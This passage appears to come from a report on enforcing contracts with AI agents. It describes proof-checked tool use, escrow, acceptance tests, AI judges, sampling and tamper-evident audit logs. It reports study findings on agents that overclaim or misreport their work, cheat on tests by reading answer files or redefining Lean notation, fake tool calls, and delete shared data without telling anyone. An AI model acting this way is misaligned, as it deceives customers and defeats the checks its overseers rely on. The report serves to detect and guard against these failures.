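Without the first condition, a call that the model did not cover would pass automatically, because there would be no outcomes to check. If the agent can see only part of the current state, its proof must hold for every state consistent with what it sees.

In the sample session, the agency earns a commission from the Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book a night there for 260 euros. The hotel has no recorded rating, so a successful call would produce a booking without the required rating of 7. This makes the statement false, and the Airlock rejects the agent's proof. The agent then asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has stored the verdict.

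The Hotel Aurora receives an 8, and the agent requests a night there for 900 euros. Nothing has been spent so far, so the proof must show that 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 and 8 ≥ 7. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the booking, which leaves 1,100 euros for the other two nights.

The same check protects against planted instructions. If an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address and the agent tries to, the Airlock blocks the action because the address is not on the approved list. The Airlock only checks whether each action would keep to the clauses, and does not recognise the email as an attack or the Belvedere booking as a conflict of interest.

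Prices and bookings may change in the time it takes to write and check a proof. Between the agent's calls, the Airlock therefore runs a control routine that takes fresh readings and closes the contract if the deadline is near. The agent states how many runs its proof allows for, and the proof must cover any changes that occur during those runs.

The agency cannot collect the fee until the agent proves that the goal has been met. The agent's first attempt fails because the visa is still pending. Once the consulate has granted the visa and the agent has booked all three nights, the Airlock releases the 300 euros without needing the family's approval, so the family cannot refuse to pay for finished work.

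### The guarantees and their assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove two guarantees. The commitment guarantee is that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The completion guarantee is that the contract closes only in an agreed way. Settlement can begin only while the goal holds, and termination only after the control routine has found one of the agreed reasons for it. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. Neither guarantee ensures that the family gets its trip, since an agent that cannot find the proofs it needs cannot act.

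The guarantees depend on the following assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest or competent. The examples of failure are illustrations.

| Assumption | What must be true | How it could fail on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Complete tool models | Each model includes everything that can happen during a call | A booking call can also renew an old reservation, and the model leaves this out |
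| Sound control routine | The routine starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and keeps them true between calls | The routine begins closing the contract too late |
| Correct execution | The Airlock runs the agreed software and carries out exactly the call it checked | Someone changes the amount after the check |
| Accurate records | The Airlock's records keep matching the world | A hotel charges more than the recorded amount |
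| Isolation | The agent has no way to act except through the Airlock | The agent knows the family's card number and books on a website |
| Accepted expert | Both parties treat the expert's verdict as true | A hotel writes its description to win a high rating from the model |
| Adequate clauses | The clauses and the goal say what the parties meant | The agent books good hotels in the wrong city |

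Engineers can greatly reduce some of these problems. The parties can confirm that the Airlock runs the agreed software by using remote attestation, in which the computer's hardware signs a record of what it is running. A sandbox without general network access can isolate the agent. The Airlock itself must also write each statement to be proved, because agents have already cheated a Lean submission system by redefining notation so that a hard statement became trivially true.

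If an agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees, even when the agent is isolated. The travel contract keeps the passport's contents from that company by hiding them from the agent.

The accuracy of the records depends partly on outside parties, such as payment providers. The Airlock records an identifier, a payee and a maximum amount for each payment before it sends the request to the provider. If the provider never charges more than that maximum, actual spending cannot exceed the recorded total. The family and the agency cannot guarantee this on their own, so they need a provider that enforces such limits.

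This structure helps with accountability because the guarantees are theorems. If a clause is broken, at least one assumption was false, and an investigator can check them one by one. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record before signing who is responsible for each assumption, what evidence supports it, and what happens if it fails. For example, the host of the Airlock could be responsible for isolation, and the payment provider for its spending limits. Such a list binds only those who agree to it, so a hotel that has never seen the contract owes the family nothing under it.

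### Policy engines

A policy engine, such as the aiAuthZ gateway, applies fixed rules to decide which actions may go ahead. Whoever writes the rules must make sure that no permitted action can cause a breach, and a simple way to do that is to make the rules too strict. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a rule that caps each of the three nights at 600 euros. It keeps spending under 2,000 euros, but it blocks a trip with one night at 900 and two at 500, which would cost 1,900. They also prove that, given the same tool models and view of the situation, no safe rule can allow an action that the proof requirement forbids.

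A policy engine that kept a running total would also allow the 1,900-euro trip, so this comparison slightly overstates the advantage of proofs. The paper acknowledges that an engine can enforce the exact rule when someone has worked it out and a program can decide it. The three travel clauses (a sum, a list of recipients and a minimum rating) are all rules of this kind. Proofs have a clearer advantage when no program can decide in general whether an action is safe, or when its consequences are too complicated for anyone to turn into a reliable rule beforehand.

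Proofs also require work that rules do not, since the agent has to find a proof for every action. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and checked their theorems in Lean, but they have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time or what a finished job costs.

### Escrow on a blockchain

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The program can hold money and release it when a condition is met. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a smart contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one. In its example, one agent deposits payment for a computation, another submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and pays.

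Most work does not come with such a proof. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that a smart contract cannot assess the meaning of a complex output, and proposes using an AI judge to supply a pass or fail verdict for the contract to act on.

Under *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for agent jobs on the Ethereum blockchain, an "evaluator" decides whether to accept the work. The client creates a job with a budget, an expiry time and one evaluator, then pays the budget into the contract. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash. From then on, only the evaluator can approve the work, which pays the provider, or reject it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator has done neither by the expiry time, anyone can then trigger a refund.

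The evaluator can be a person, a company, another program or the client itself. A client who is also the evaluator can reject good work, keep it and take the money back. Even with an independent evaluator, the provider loses its fee if the evaluator does nothing, because the money returns to the client when the job expires. The travel contract avoids this, since the agency's agent can trigger payment by proving that the goal was met. An ERC-8183 job could work similarly if the evaluator were a program that checked proofs.

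Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of such systems, that an escrow can work perfectly and still pay on an approval that is weak evidence of the work's quality. Of the 12 systems and standards they examined, seven offered some protection against the acceptance of bad work, subject to extra conditions, and five offered none. AP2 is among the five because it authorises payments without checking what the buyer gets. They also found no established way in ERC-8183 for a provider to get good work accepted when the evaluator refuses.

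A client could try to reduce the risk by choosing a provider with a good record. ERC-8183 recommends another Ethereum standard, ERC-8004, for reputations, but for now its scores are a poor basis for choosing a provider. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004's first months on three blockchains in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as fake identities acting together. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was less than six US cents.

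A smart contract controls only what happens on its blockchain. The Airlock can also control bookings, emails and documents, and can use a blockchain as one way to pay. Both can act on false information about the outside world, as when a smart contract pays on a false delivery report or the Airlock relies on a false booking confirmation.

### Terms that nobody wrote down

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the clauses express what the parties meant. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews why economists and lawyers consider complete contracts practically impossible. People cannot foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some facts at a reasonable cost. Parties also leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate, or to have a judge decide later with better information. Even "deliver 100 pounds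 of peas next Tuesday for $200" is incomplete, because the buyer does not intend to pay for rotten peas and neither side expects a delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

People can work with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box carried across a room. When a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract does not mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

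The argument concerns how to design goals for AI systems, but it applies directly to contracts that software enforces, and Ciliberto and colleagues cite it as a limit of their own approach. A proof checker checks only the written clauses and cannot ask, as a judge would, what the parties would reasonably have expected.

The travel contract's goal formula, for example, requires three booked nights and a visa but does not name a destination, so highly rated rooms in the wrong city would satisfy it. It also does not require the agency to wait for the visa before booking, and in the sample session the agent books the Aurora while the visa is still pending. If the consulate then refused the visa, the family would get back its 300 euros but might still have to pay for the rooms. A careful human travel agent would probably have looked for free cancellation without being told.

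Software enforcement can make such a gap more costly for the client. Under an ordinary contract, the family could hold back the fee until the agency corrected the booking. The Airlock pays as soon as it accepts the proof, so the family would have to pursue the agency to get its money back. Precise clauses can also block a booking that everyone would want. If the last suitable room brought the total to 2,010 euros, a human agent could phone the family and ask, but this agent could not book the room unless the contract included a way to obtain consent.

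Ciliberto and colleagues reply that many contracts concern the same few operations, such as payments, bookings and access to documents. The parties could start from templates that others have reviewed, and reuse "capability modules", which package a tool with its model and the proofs about it. One payment module could serve many contracts with different budgets. They also suggest using AI systems to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but that nobody would want. Such a system might show the family a trip whose flight and hotel are on different dates.

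Templates and drafting systems are a good answer for familiar gaps. A travel template would soon include the destination and the cancellation terms, because the first few users would complain. They help less with unusual jobs and unforeseen events, where people most depend on a judge. Nobody has yet tested how many gaps they would catch. For now, it seems sensible to use software to enforce only the clauses whose meaning is clear, and to leave the rest to an ordinary contract.

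### Which clauses of the invoice job fit

The wholesaler and the vendor could divide their contract along those lines.

| Clause | Can software enforce it? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 200,000 euros in total | Yes | The bank never charges more than the recorded amounts |
| Pay only accounts in the supplier register | Yes | The register contains the right account numbers |
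| Pay no more for an order than the value of the goods delivered | Yes | The delivery records are correct |
| Do not send a transfer again because the bank is slow | Yes | The bank recognises a repeated identifier |
| Pay each debt only once | Partly | Someone has to judge whether two invoices are for the same debt |
| Reject an invoice only if the wholesaler owes nothing on it | Partly | The records may not show whether a disputed debt exists |
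| Help to recover mistaken payments | No | Software can withhold the fee, but it cannot make the vendor help |
| Act in the wholesaler's interest | No | The parties would first have to replace the phrase with specific rules |

The clause on delivered goods shows how a proof would work here. Before each payment, the agent would have to prove that

paid + pending + new payment ≤ value delivered

for that order. If the supplier delivered goods worth 67 euros, the first payment passes because 0 + 0 + 67 ≤ 67. A second payment fails because the left side is now 134, even if the bank has not yet confirmed the first. Like the ledger check in the wholesaler's mandate, this proof would not catch a duplicate paired with the wrong order.

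Preventing duplicate payments requires a different safeguard. The payment module of Ciliberto and colleagues gives each payment an identifier and reuses it if it retries the payment. A bank that supports these identifiers recognizes the retry as a repeat of the first request and pays only once.

The wholesaler could also put the 6,000-euro fee in escrow, but it would need to word the goal carefully. If the goal required only that the agent pay or reject every invoice, the agent could reject all 3,000 and collect the full fee. A safer goal would allow a rejection only when the records meet a stated condition, such as showing that an earlier payment already covers the delivery. The agent would return any other doubtful invoices, and the Airlock would reduce the fee by 2 euros for each one returned.

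Another obstacle is that the vendor uses a chain of agents, while *Proof-Carrying Contracts* covers only one agent under one contract and leaves subcontracts to a later paper. The vendor's paying agent could work inside an Airlock now, but the guarantees would not cover the reading and matching agents, whose output would enter as data that may be wrong.

The parties could appoint an expert to compare similar invoices before payment and catch duplicates that the arithmetic misses. If the expert wrongly decided that two copies of one invoice were separate debts, the Airlock would accept that decision and allow the second payment.

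## Checking that the work was done

Deductions, refunds and escrow all depend on someone finding out whether the agent did the job. The easiest evidence to get is the agent's own final report, which may also describe steps that nobody else saw. Recent studies compared such reports with records of the agents' actions and found that the reports were often wrong.

### How reliable an agent's report is

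Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming, in which an agent reports more work than the evidence shows. They gave agents five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set of files was small enough for every model to read in full and contained one to four planted defects. The instructions put no pressure on the agent to cheat and asked it to explain how it had scoped its review. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

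A program searched the output of the agent's tools and counted a file as covered if at least one line unique to that file appeared there. By this lenient standard, agents left out at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A language model then classified what the agent told the user about its coverage.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.4% |
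| Left files out and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in another 66%, so a customer who looked only for false statements would rate it too highly. The agents that disclosed their gaps missed the most defects, but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete.

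These rates probably overstate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. More important for a customer deciding whether to accept work, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Users could therefore learn very little from the claim about how much an agent had read.

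Delegating to sub-agents did not solve the problem. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited sub-agents. Agents with sub-agents covered more files, but when they still left some out, they failed to disclose it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5, in which the company acknowledges that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. In the invoice job, the vendor's agent could likewise pass on an unverified claim from the matching agent.

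Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They collected 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were false or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the work, for example by declaring an unfinished job complete. Because this sample included only claims that users had challenged, the researchers also drew 435 reports at random and checked them against the records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of these reports. Some of the errors they describe are small, such as a wrong count of files.

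Agents had actually done much of the work behind their false claims. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the customer's copy had not changed. Another reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes).

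Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found similar complaints. Their classifier picked out 6,623 descriptions of failures in delegated work, and in 10.3% of these, the agent had reported an action it never took. The posts can't show how common such misreporting is, because people write about what they noticed and found annoying. In the accompanying survey, users often responded to misreporting by checking the agent's output themselves. One participant routinely reviewed every change instead of trusting the agent's summary.

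A customer could also ask the agent whether it broke any rules. In experiments by the UK government's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

### Errors, overclaiming and cheating

Suppose the wholesaler's acceptance test compares the supplier ledger with the bank statement. If the reading agent misreads a blurred invoice and the supplier receives the wrong amount, that is an error. If the vendor's agent reports that it checked all 3,000 delivery notes but opened only 2,000, it has overclaimed, even if every payment is correct. If it edits the ledger to match a wrong payment, it has cheated by passing the test in a way that defeats its purpose.

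The wholesaler can detect each of these problems without establishing what the agent intended. It can find the error by comparing payments with debts, the overclaim by comparing the report with a record of which files the agent opened, and the cheating by checking the ledger's change history. The contract could reasonably treat them differently. It might allow three wrong payments per thousand as errors, but an edited ledger makes every other result doubtful and should give the wholesaler the right to stop the job.

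Researchers usually call cheating by AI systems "reward hacking". The security company Gray Swan publishes cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The rates below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

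| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Rates for Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer needs to know which model a vendor's agent uses, not just which company developed the model. Even the lowest rate adds up over many jobs. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of a company's jobs, the chance of at least one case in 100 jobs would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. Nobody knows whether the rate for matching invoices would resemble the average of Gray Swan's scenarios. Users may not notice the cases that do occur. Mittal and colleagues asked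 17 people about agents that only appear to succeed, for instance by exploiting the way someone evaluates them, and four had experienced this.

### Inspecting the end state

The most direct check is to examine the result itself rather than the report. For the invoice job, a program can compare the bank statement with the supplier ledger and list every pair of payments that went to the same supplier for the same amount. This takes seconds and covers all 3,000 payments. The list will include some legitimate pairs, such as two months' rent, and will omit a duplicate if the two copies of the invoice had different amounts.

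An end-state check shows that certain records have certain values at a certain time. Its main weakness is that somebody has to choose the right records. In the two coding cases above, the tests and the health check were genuine, but they checked something other than what the customer needed. Yang and colleagues suggest asking whether the evidence belongs to the named item and version. For payments, that means getting a statement for the account in the mandate after the last transfer has cleared. The statement has to come from the bank, because one from the vendor's agent would be a form of self-report.

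A check can also miss damage outside the records it covers. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The result would have passed a test of free disk space. An acceptance test should therefore also cover what the agent had to leave alone, for example by comparing suppliers' bank details before and after the job.

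### Running tests

A test uses the agent's work and compares the result with the expected one. Programmers test software this way, and once they have written the tests, they can rerun them with almost no effort. In the invoice job, the wholesaler could mix 20 known duplicates into the old invoices it uses for the shadow-mode trial. If the agent proposes to pay three of the duplicates, it has missed 15% of them.

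A test result applies only to the conditions of the test. In the study by Yang and colleagues, an agent tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the program would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Similarly, testing an agent on 20 duplicate invoices with the same numbers as the originals shows nothing about how it handles a duplicate whose number it has misread.

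Agents can also pass a test without doing the work. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, examined 1,518 records of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's files. The strictest instructions Kouremetis tested, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them.

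The conditions for acceptance can themselves encourage cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even among agents that saw that an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% cheated. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a different problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier submissions.

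These results suggest that a customer should use tests that the agent can neither see nor change, run on a machine without access to published answers. They also suggest that a vendor should remove rejected work from any record its agents share, because other agents can learn the trick from it even if it carries a label. With hidden tests, the vendor cannot tell in advance whether the work will pass. The contract can address this by stating the rule and hiding only the test cases. The vendor would know that every supplier must receive exactly what it is owed, but not which invoices the wholesaler will check.

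### Human review

Some requirements are too hard to turn into a test. A person can judge whether a report is useful or a design is attractive, and may spot a fault that no one thought to test for. But human review takes time. If checking one payment took three minutes and a clerk cost 30 euros an hour, checking all 3,000 would take 150 hours and cost 4,500 euros, three-quarters of the vendor's 6,000-euro fee.

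Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used human graders to find out whether models could do its own work. The first study gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to people. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

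A November follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A buyer who relied on the index would not have expected this difference.

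Hong and colleagues give several reasons for such gaps. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. Real work also requires an agent to gather context and use several tools. The studies cover only one organisation's tasks, so the scores would differ elsewhere. But they illustrate a problem with percentages in contracts, because an average of 65% does not mean Epoch could have used 65% of the work as delivered. No model reached the employee standard on any task, so a vendor paid only for work of that standard would have earned nothing. The vendor might have earned something under a lower standard, because two Claude models matched a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

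### A second model as judge

A language model can read 3,000 payment files faster and more cheaply than a clerk, but its verdicts can be wrong in two ways. It may miss faults (low recall), or many of its alarms may be false (low precision). A customer needs to know how often each error occurs.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra as a judge of work reports. They gave it each report and the record of the agent's actions, then compared its findings with human annotations of 2,356 claims. In one version, they simply asked the model to find unfaithful claims. In the other, called FaithDetector, they gave it guidance on the scope of completion, the source of evidence, reported observations and technical explanations, based on patterns they had found earlier.

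| Judge | False or unsupported claims found (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra with guidance (FaithDetector) | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The same model missed 40% of the bad claims with a simple request and 13% with guidance. A contract that only requires review by an AI model therefore leaves out much of what determines the quality of the review. Some of FaithDetector's remaining alarms came from excessive strictness. One was for a claim that an installation had created a certain file. The installation normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because no one had looked for the file afterwards.

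Even a good judge produces many false alarms when faults are rare. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2% of sound claims. A judge of invoices with the same error rates would catch about 35 of the 40 duplicates but also flag about 66 of the 2,960 correct payments, so roughly two in three alarms would be false. Its precision would be lower than FaithDetector's 91% because only 1.3% of the payments are wrong, compared with about a fifth of the claims in the study. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs but raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

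False alarms are manageable if a person examines them. The clerk would check 101 payments instead of 3,000, and checking those 101 would take about five hours. False alarms are a bigger problem if payment to the vendor depends automatically on the judge's verdict, because the vendor would lose its fee on dozens of correct payments.

Judges may also be biased. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model grade an agent built on the same model. Yang and colleagues cite a system, trained on a judge's scores, that learned to raise them by inserting assurances of success, without becoming more accurate. It is safer to give the judge the bank and ledger records without the agent's description of them. The parties can measure the judge's error rates on payments whose status they already know, and measure them again whenever the model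 or its instructions change.

### Watching the process

Another approach is to check how the agent worked. The coverage check by Smyth and colleagues is a simple example. It needs only a program that searches the recorded output of the agent's tools for lines from each file. The program does not judge quality, but its results can contradict a claim such as "I reviewed every file" with almost no effort. The wholesaler could use the same method to check whether the matching agent ever opened the delivery notes.

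A file missing from the list of files an agent opened is a strong sign of a problem, but a complete list is only weak evidence of good work. The agent failed to report a planted defect 98% of the time when some or all of the evidence for it was missing from its tool output, and 17% of the time even when all the evidence had appeared there. Among runs that covered every file, 18% had read less than half of the lines.

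Process checks are most valuable when the result is hard to judge, as when a search for defects finds none, and less useful when the customer can inspect the result directly. If an agent has paid a supplier the right amount, and only once, the order in which it opened the documents hardly matters. Requiring fixed steps can also prevent a vendor from finding a cheaper method that works just as well.

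The record of an agent's work has to come from outside the agent, because a log that the agent can rewrite is another form of self-report. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game the test. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Mittal and colleagues recommend showing users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short video replay. Most people would find these easier to follow than a raw log, though they would have to watch the right part.

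### Proof that a program ran

A vendor that promises to use an expensive model could secretly use a cheap one, and a customer who sees only the output may not notice. A cryptographic proof can rule this out. The vendor runs a program P on an input x, obtains an output y, and computes a proof that P produces y from x. Anyone can check the proof quickly without repeating the computation. Some versions, called zero-knowledge proofs, also keep x secret. Producing the proof usually takes the vendor far more computing than running the program, which can make the method impractical for a large language model.

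Hardware attestation, which can confirm what software the Airlock runs, is cheaper, but the customer has to trust the manufacturer of the chip that signs the record and trust that nobody has broken the chip's protection. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the customer can rerun a few cases instead of using either method.

These methods establish that P turned x into y, but not that P was suited to the job or that x was true. If the agreed model pairs an invoice with the wrong order, a valid proof will show only that the agreed model made that pairing. If one of the inputs is a criminal's invoice, the proof will show only that the program processed it correctly. The Lean proofs in the travel contract are different because they show whether an action complies with the clauses, regardless of which program chose it.

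A proof of computation is more useful when P is the acceptance test itself. Suppose P adds up all payments for each order and checks whether any total exceeds the value of the goods delivered. A proof that P ran on the bank's signed statement and the wholesaler's delivery records and found no excess shows that those records contain none. The vendor could rely on this result even if the wholesaler kept its delivery records confidential. The result would have the same limits as the ledger check in the wholesaler's mandate.

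### How many payments to check

Software can examine all 3,000 payments, but only for faults that somebody has described in a rule. For the others, the wholesaler can have a clerk check a random sample. Suppose 40 payments are faulty. A payment drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − 40/3,000, so a sample of n payments misses every faulty one with a probability of about

(1 − 40/3,000)ⁿ

At three minutes and 1.50 euros per payment, this gives:

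| Payments checked | Chance of missing all 40 | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 90 |
| 100 | 26% | 150 |
| 150 | 13% | 225 |
| 224 | 5% | 336 |
| 344 | 1% | 516 |

The formula allows the clerk to draw the same payment twice. Without repeats, the chances of finding a fault are slightly better. In that case, 60 checks miss every fault 44% of the time, and 216 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. With or without repeats, a 95% chance takes about 220 checks.

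The calculation assumes that the clerk recognises a faulty payment on seeing it. If the clerk recognises only 80% of them, the sample has to grow from 224 to about 280. Each payment in a duplicate pair can seem correct on its own, but a clerk who also looks up the supplier's other payments can find the fault from either one. This raises the number of payments that would reveal a fault from 40 to 80 of the 3,000, and lowers the chance that 60 checks miss them all to about 20%.

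Finding one fault is much easier than finding them all. A sample of 224 contains only about three of the 40 faults on average. The contract could therefore require a full check at the vendor's expense if the sample contains even one fault. If the wholesaler instead deducted money only for the faults in its sample, the deduction needed to make careful work worthwhile would rise to 240 euros in the simple case described earlier, because 60 checks would have only a 2% chance of catching any given fault.

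The wholesaler should draw the sample after the agent has finished, using random numbers that the vendor cannot predict. Otherwise the vendor could handle the chosen invoices carefully and neglect the rest. The wholesaler could check all the large payments and sample only the small ones, since one wrong payment of 5,000 euros costs more than 40 duplicates averaging 67 euros.

If the wholesaler checks 60 payments and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 5%, which still allows for nearly 150 wrong payments. A limit of three errors per thousand permits nine in this job. To be 95% confident that there are no more than nine, the wholesaler would have to check about 780 different payments and find no errors. This would cost roughly 1,170 euros, almost a fifth of the vendor's fee.

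## Audit records and what they can prove

A sample of payments can reveal duplicates but not how they happened or who approved them. To find that out, the wholesaler needs an audit record, a stored account of the agents' instructions, permissions, actions and results. How much the record proves depends on what it contains and who wrote it.

### What a useful record contains

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that saves each of an agent's actions as a structured entry, from the action the model proposed to the effect it had. A full set of entries, adapted to the invoice job, would contain the following.

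| Content | In the invoice job |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The wholesaler's request, and the wording of each hand-over to another agent |
| Authority | The mandate in force, and the rule that allowed or blocked the payment |
| Model and version | The model behind each agent, and the version of the software around it |
| Inputs | The invoice, order and delivery note that the agent read, each with its hash |
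| Tool calls | The exact transfer request, with account, amount and payment identifier |
| Results | The bank's reply, including errors and delays |
| Approvals | Who approved the payment, when, and what the screen showed |
| Time | The time of each step and its place in the sequence |

The recorder has separate fields for the action the model proposed and the command that ran. The model might propose one transfer while the software around it sends two because the bank was slow to respond, and a record of the proposal alone would omit the second. When one agent passes work to another, the new entry refers to the request in the first agent's log, so an investigator can follow a job from one company to the next.

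Short audit records often omit important details. AIMS, an Internet standards draft on agent identity, sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that these include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and show that an agent made a payment, but not who received it.

Structured fields also make a record easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated it. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry. They had designed both the failure and the searches, so the results of a real investigation would probably be less clear.

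### How a hash chain exposes a change

A log is little use in a dispute if its owner can rewrite it without being detected. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The log below has three entries, with invented four-character hashes (a common type has 64 characters).

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, invoice 118 matched to order 52 | none | a3f1 |
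| 2 | 09:02, paid 76 euros | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | 09:05, invoice 118 closed | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose the wholesaler owed 67 euros, and the vendor later changes "76" to "67" in entry 2 to hide the mistake. The hash of entry 2 is now 41d8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7c20. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 2 can see that it doesn't match the one in entry 3.

The vendor can get around this by rewriting entry 3 as well. It replaces 7c20 with 41d8, which gives entry 3 a new hash, 0b6e, and the chain is consistent again. Signatures don't prevent this, because the vendor holds the signing key and can sign the new entries. A signature protects the log against outsiders and makes it hard for the vendor to deny having written it.

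Anchoring a log's hash with an outside party makes later changes to the log detectable. If the vendor had sent the hash e95b to someone else at 09:06, that person could later compare it with 0b6e and see that the log had changed. A hash does not reveal the text it was computed from, so the recipient would learn nothing about the invoices.

Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor batches of entries, usually 100 at a time. The software combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash M represents the whole batch. An auditor can then confirm that one entry belongs to the batch by using seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 entries. Each batch is also linked to the one before:

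Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two values, and Rₜ is the value the software publishes for batch t. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the remaining records.

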